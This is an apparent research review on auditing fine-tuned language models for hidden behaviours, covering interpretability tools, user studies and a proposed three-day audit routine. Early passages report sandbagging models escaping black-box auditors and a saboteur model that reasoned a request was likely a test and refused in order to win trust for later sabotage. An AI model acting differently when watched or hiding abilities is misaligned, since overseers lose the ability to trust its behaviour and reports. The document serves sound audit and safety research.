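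In a 2025 auditing game, the UK AI Security Institute tested whether auditors could detect which models were sandbagging. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access was not enough for the auditors to identify them. This is a reason not to choose tools by their AuditBench scores alone. Most of the behaviours planted in AuditBench make the model's answers odd in some way, whereas a model that sandbags well answers like a weaker but ordinary model.

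A model may also behave better during an audit if it recognises the audit as a test. In one test conversation, an employee ordered one of Anthropic's saboteur models to release another model without permission. The saboteur wrote in its reasoning that the request might be a test, and that refusing could build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later. It then refused, correctly pointing out that the employee's authorisation didn't exist. Somebody who saw only the refusal would have counted it in the model's favour.

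Malware analysts have long had this problem. Some malware checks the computer's language, time zone or files and does nothing harmful if they suggest it is running on an analyst's machine. Most of the analysts Yong Wong and colleagues interviewed had ways to get around such checks. Five set up a machine to resemble the intended victim's or to defeat the checks. Sixteen used techniques such as skipping the check in a debugger or removing it from the program. Even so, *Comparing Malware Evasion Theory with Practice*, a later study by the same group, says that analyzing evasive malware is still a daunting task.

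An auditor can make test conversations more realistic, just as a malware analyst can disguise the analysis machine. Removing a model's suspicion that it is being tested is harder, because that suspicion isn't a single instruction that someone can skip. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Hua and colleagues (2025) on steering models that recognise tests so that they act as if they were in normal use. But steering can have side effects, such as the false confessions in AuditBench.

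A model can also suspect a test without changing its behaviour. An auditor could look for a change by comparing the conversations in which the model wrote that it might be in a test with those in which it didn't. But if the model wrote this in, say, 96% of 2,100 conversations, the second group would contain only about 84. In some of those, the model may have suspected a test without writing it down.

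## Tools and a routine for an auditor with a deadline

Votipka and colleagues ended their study of 16 reverse engineers with five guidelines for designing reverse-engineering tools. They drew these from what they had watched people do, and they say that someone still has to test whether following them helps. For each guideline they looked for the closest existing tool for binaries and explained where it fell short:

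| Guideline | Closest tool | Shortcoming |
|---|---|---|
| Match the phases of work | Platforms such as IDA Pro | Users have to find and combine analyses themselves |
| Show results in the context of the code | Lighthouse, which highlights the code that a run reached | Users can't ask a question from a line of code |
| Pass data between static and dynamic views | None for complex analyses | Hard to display both kinds of information together |
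| Let the user choose the precision | Hex-Rays | Only two settings, pseudo-code and assembly |
| Support renaming and notes | DREAM++ | Makes a fixed set of improvements and doesn't learn from the user's |

### The guidelines applied to networks

A tool that matched the phases of work would support an audit from the first tests of behaviour to the last experiment. Neuronpedia, the public catalogue of features, comes closest. Its users can search 50 million features and other directions, either by label or by running a text through a model to see which are active. They can then make an attribution graph or steer the model. But these tools mostly start from a prompt or concept the user already has in mind, so an auditor has to get an overview of the model elsewhere. The model under audit may also be private, and the catalogue covers public models.

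Seth and colleagues complain that programs for finding a circuit, checking it and using it to change a model come from separate papers and store their results in incompatible formats. Their library, CircuitKIT, connects all three steps, but the user still has to know which behaviour to explain.

A tool shouldn't force its users through the phases in order, though. Nyre-Yu and colleagues saw their analysts jump constantly between setting goals, guessing, gathering information and reviewing, with no clear phases.

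People may ignore a tool if they have to look elsewhere for the context of its results. The reverse engineers who began by listing strings did so inside a disassembler, where a few clicks lead to the code that uses each string, and none used the separate command that prints strings. For a network, the nearest equivalents of the code are the prompt and the attribution graph. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) shows how to test a guess without leaving the graph. On the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, suppressing the Texas features changed the answer from Austin to Albany, the capital of New York, and adding a California feature changed it to Sacramento.

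The main limitation is text length. Graphs of Qwen3-4B could once cover only 64 word fragments, far fewer than most audit conversations contain. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) reports that a faster engine has since allowed Neuronpedia to raise such limits, but a graph of a long conversation would have many more parts to read.

A network's static view is its weights, and its dynamic view is the activations on a particular prompt. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes Weightpedia, a community project that connects the two. Weightpedia's developers set a single weight to zero, measure the effect on many texts, and show examples from across the range of effects. However, they study a model that OpenAI trained on Python code to have few nonzero weights. In an ordinary model, a single weight probably matters too little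 for this to be informative.

For ordinary models, the same post describes graphs of Qwen3-1.7B that show which features make the model attend from one position to another. Earlier graphs took that attention as given. Other new displays cover only the dynamic side. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* is meant to reveal steps that a model doesn't write down, such as "spider" when someone asks how many legs a web-spinning animal has. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out that the lens shows which variables are present but little about how the model computes them.

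Reverse engineers often chose a less precise tool because they knew its faults. One worked mainly in the Hex-Rays decompiler, and when its output seemed to contain an infinite loop, he suspected the decompiler because programmers rarely write infinite loops. CircuitKIT offers 13 methods for finding circuits in neural networks, from quick estimates to a slow search that removes connections one at a time, but Seth and colleagues have tested only six of them across several model families. Unlike the engineers, auditors don't know how each of their methods tends to fail. They could learn some of this by practising on artificial data with known answers, such as SynthSAEBench, a 16,000-feature test set for sparse autoencoders.

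Of the 16 reverse engineers, 14 renamed variables and 14 took notes. One said that a call to `40F880` meant nothing to him until he renamed the function "read file". In Neuronpedia's graphs, users can group features that seem to do one job and steer them together. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes an interface in which users can also draw links between groups. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model for the labelling, which saves time but removes any benefit the auditor would get from writing the notes.

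When someone renames a function in a disassembler, the new name appears at every call to that function. An auditor needs the same for features, so that a name given in one graph appears in every later graph and comparison. The name's author and test results should appear with it, since a wrong name would spread just as easily.

### What studies of users have measured

Barez and colleagues suggest a simple way to judge whether an explanation helps people:

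explanation utility = *P*(correct prediction with it) − *P*(correct prediction without it)

If people predict a model's answers correctly 70% of the time with an attribution graph and 55% without it, the graph's utility is 15 percentage points. Few studies of interpretability tools have measured utility this directly.

The largest is by Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*. They had 246 people chat with a small Llama model for ten minutes and then rate it on six traits, such as empathy and sycophancy. Some people saw a chart of the traits based on the model's activations before the chat began, some saw a chart that changed after every message, and the rest saw none. The researchers scored each person as follows:

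error = √(average of (rating − activation score)²)

Ratings and scores ran from −1 to 1. Someone who was off by 0.6 on three traits and right on the other three would have an error of √0.18, or about 0.42. In a first session without charts, errors averaged about 0.6 to 0.7. In the second session, people with either chart had lower errors than those without, by about a third of a standard deviation (*p* = 0.008). People with the changing chart had lower errors than those with the fixed one, by a similar amount (*p* = 0.037). People who never saw a chart became more confident that they could predict the model, though their ratings were no better.

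The correct answers in this experiment came from the same activation scores as the charts, which gave people who saw a chart an advantage. Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to judge the whole conversation rather than copy a single reading. They also checked that the scores rose when instructions asked for more of a trait. But one participant ignored the chart, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest rating for empathy. This counted as a large error because the empathy score was negative throughout. If the replies were kind, the participant may have described the model's behaviour better than the chart did. The result shows that people can learn to agree with an internal measurement, but that agreement is useful only to the extent that the measurement predicts what the model does.

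*Neural Transparency* (2025), an earlier study of a fixed chart, used the same kind of standard. It found that people who wrote instructions for their own chatbots overestimated the desirable traits their instructions would activate and underestimated the undesirable ones.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface for activation patching on 61 people with no background in AI research. The interface shows a grid with a cell for each layer and position, containing the word closest to the model's state there. When the user drags a cell from the grid for a sentence about the Eiffel Tower onto the grid for one about the Colosseum, the predicted city changes from Rome to Paris. Those who used it later answered an average of 7.44 of 13 questions about language models correctly, compared with 8.66 for people who had used Transformer Explainer, a popular teaching tool.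 The difference could be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers to 0.34 more).

The questions covered general facts, such as why models have a limit on text length, so the answers are a poor measure of how well people can investigate a model. Their behaviour during the session is more relevant. With PatchLens, 21 of 32 people tried prompts of their own, compared with 1 of 29 with the other tool. Freedom to explore also has a drawback. In an earlier workshop with 13 philosophy students, one student made more graphs than there was time to read.

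*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) reports much higher scores. Eighteen computer science students used heatmaps and circuit graphs with explanations written by a language model, and their average comprehension scores ranged from 95% for novices to 100% for experts. But the study had no group without the tool, so we can't tell how much it helped, and the questions may have been easy.

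Two studies recruited people with more relevant experience. In *ConceptViz* (2025), 12 students who had taken part in language-model research evaluated a tool for exploring features. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) tested how the format of a feature's description affects what practitioners understand. A brief search turned up no experiments that randomly assigned human auditors to work with or without interpretability tools and counted the hidden behaviours they found, but some may exist.

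### A three-day audit of one fine-tuned model

This routine is for one auditor who can run code, works eight hours a day, and has the weights of both the fine-tuned model and its base. The way it divides the hours is a proposal, since no experiment has compared alternatives.

| Step | Hours | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 1 | One sentence that evidence could answer | Inferred |
| Overview | 4 | Suspicious conversations, pairs of similar prompts | Tested in model audits |
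| Comparison with the base | 4 | Answers, words and features that changed | Tested in model audits |
| Ranked list of suspects | 2 | About six possible behaviours, in order | Reading examples before labels: tested on code readers. Ranking: inferred |
| Tests | 9 | A verdict on each suspect, or a note of what is left | Inferred |
| Written finding | 4 | Claims, evidence and gaps | Inferred |

The steps marked as tested still rest on limited evidence. The model audits used planted behaviours, and the auditor was usually an AI agent. Only one study, of nine developers, supports reading examples before labels.

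Suppose an insurance company has fine-tuned a public chat model to answer its customers, and a regulator has asked for an audit. The auditor can use a specific question, such as "Does the model discourage customers from making valid claims, and if so, when?", to decide what to look for and which differences to ignore. A question like "Is the model fair?" is too vague to guide the work.

For the overview, the auditor has a language model write several hundred varied customer messages and score the answers. The auditor reads the most suspicious conversations first, then about 30 random ones to learn what ordinary answers look like. The auditor is looking for pairs of nearly identical messages that get different treatment.

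The auditor then sends the same messages to the base model. The auditor also compares the two models' scores for possible next words, on both insurance texts and random web pages. These comparisons come before any work on features because they need no training. If time remains, the auditor looks for features that changed. For public models, Lin and colleagues mention a community tool that shows a base-model feature and a chat-model feature side by side.

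By the ninth hour there are usually more ideas than time to test them. According to Nanda's notes, Yona chooses from his map of possible routes by roughly estimating which are worth the effort. One way to do this is:

priority = chance that it is real × seriousness / hours needed

| Suspected behaviour | Chance | Seriousness (1–10) | Hours | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the company's own policies over better ones | 60% | 4 | 1 | 2.4 |
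| Discourages claims if the customer mentions a lawyer | 20% | 9 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Explains claims less accurately in Spanish | 30% | 6 | 2 | 0.9 |

The numbers are guesses, but writing them down makes it harder to start with whichever suspect happens to be the most interesting.

To test the suspicion about lawyers, the auditor could write 200 messages about valid claims and vary one detail in each. Suppose these are the results:

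| Model | Detail in the message | Discouraging answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | A lawyer | 30 |
| Fine-tuned | An accountant | 9 |
| Fine-tuned | Neither | 8 |
| Base | A lawyer | 7 |

Differences this large would rarely arise by chance. They establish the behaviour, one trigger, and a link to the fine-tuning, all before the auditor has looked inside the model.

Features are useful at this point because the real trigger may be broader than the mention of a lawyer. The auditor finds the features that are more active when a message mentions a lawyer and reads their example passages before their labels. If one feature also responds to ombudsmen and regulators, the auditor can write new messages that mention them. The auditor can then suppress the feature to test whether it contributes to the discouraging answers. Even if that test fails, the new messages may have revealed another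 trigger.

### When to stop and when to switch

Yona begins each day by writing down a question and tries to answer it by the evening. Nanda's notes describe this habit and the time limits as Yona's own method rather than a standard one in the profession. Adapted to nine hours of tests, the method might give these rules:

1. Before testing a suspect, write down a time limit of at most two hours and a result that would count against the suspicion.
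2. Run the cheapest test that could produce that result first. If the suspicion fails it, check the test for mistakes once and then drop the suspect.
3. When the time is up, write two lines on what is known and what to try next, then move on, even if there are ideas left.
4. After every suspect has had a turn, estimate the priorities again. An old suspect may now be a better choice than a new one.
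5. If two tests in a row take much longer than predicted, increase the remaining estimates and cut the bottom of the list.
6. Stop testing after 20 hours in total, whatever the state of the work.

The two-hour limit is a guess. In the study by Nyre-Yu and colleagues, four of the twelve analysts found the flaw, taking between 57 and 93 minutes, and we don't know whether the other eight needed a little more time or a different approach. Yona finds a colleague or a break most useful when a line of inquiry may be a dead end, so an auditor working alone might explain the problem to somebody at the end of each day.

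The written finding should list the suspects that the auditor dropped or never reached, so that a reader doesn't mistake them for cleared ones. If a behaviour never appeared, the auditor can say how common it might still be. The chance of seeing no cases in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the true rate. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of roughly:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If 300 test conversations turn up no cases, the true rate could still be about 1%. This estimate holds only if real conversations resemble the tests and the model doesn't behave better when a conversation looks like a test.

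### Why build tools for human readers?

One could object that all this effort should go into behavioural tests and automated auditors instead. Varied automatic prompts beat activation-based tools in the comparison by Sheshadri and colleagues, and the expert who identified Anthropic's saboteurs worked from transcripts. Even for interpretability work, Lin expects users of Neuronpedia's new engine to run it through their own AI agents.

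Evidence from inside a model can also make a report look better than it is. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) compared audit reports on 60 cases. Reports cited an average of 3.87 pieces of evidence when only the model's visible behaviour was available, and 10.13 when the evidence came from its internals. When the internal evidence was shuffled as a control for relevance, they still cited 9.65. A long list of features in a report therefore doesn't show that the features matter.

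The objection is right that most of the hours should go to behavioural work. The overview and most of the tests in the three-day routine are behavioural, and the user studies don't justify spending a day browsing features.

Even if an agent does the audit, a person still has to decide whether to believe its report. If the agent reports that the model discourages customers who mention a lawyer from making claims, the person can check this with a few prompts. If it reports that the model is hiding an ability, or that it found nothing wrong, a few prompts aren't enough, because a model that holds back or recognises tests can give ordinary answers. The person then needs to see which parts of the model the agent examined and to repeat its main experiment. An interface that links each finding to the relevant features and lets the reader suppress them would make this much quicker. Most of the software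 behind it would serve agents too, so supporting human readers may take little extra work.

Results on planted behaviours may also not carry over to natural ones, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns, so the evidence against internal tools may not hold in real audits.

The reply assumes that such an interface would help people catch mistakes they would otherwise miss, and the user studies don't show that. *Pando* (2026) describes a test for AI agents that someone could adapt. The researchers train a hidden decision rule into a model and show every agent the same ten questions and answers. Some agents also get an interpretability tool's output for those ten questions, and all the agents then predict the model's answers to new ones. In a version for people, every participant would receive an automated auditor's report on a model with a known rule, and half the reports would be wrong.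 A random half of the participants would also get the interface. If they rejected no more of the wrong reports than the other participants, or rejected as many correct reports as wrong ones, the money would be better spent on more behavioural tests.
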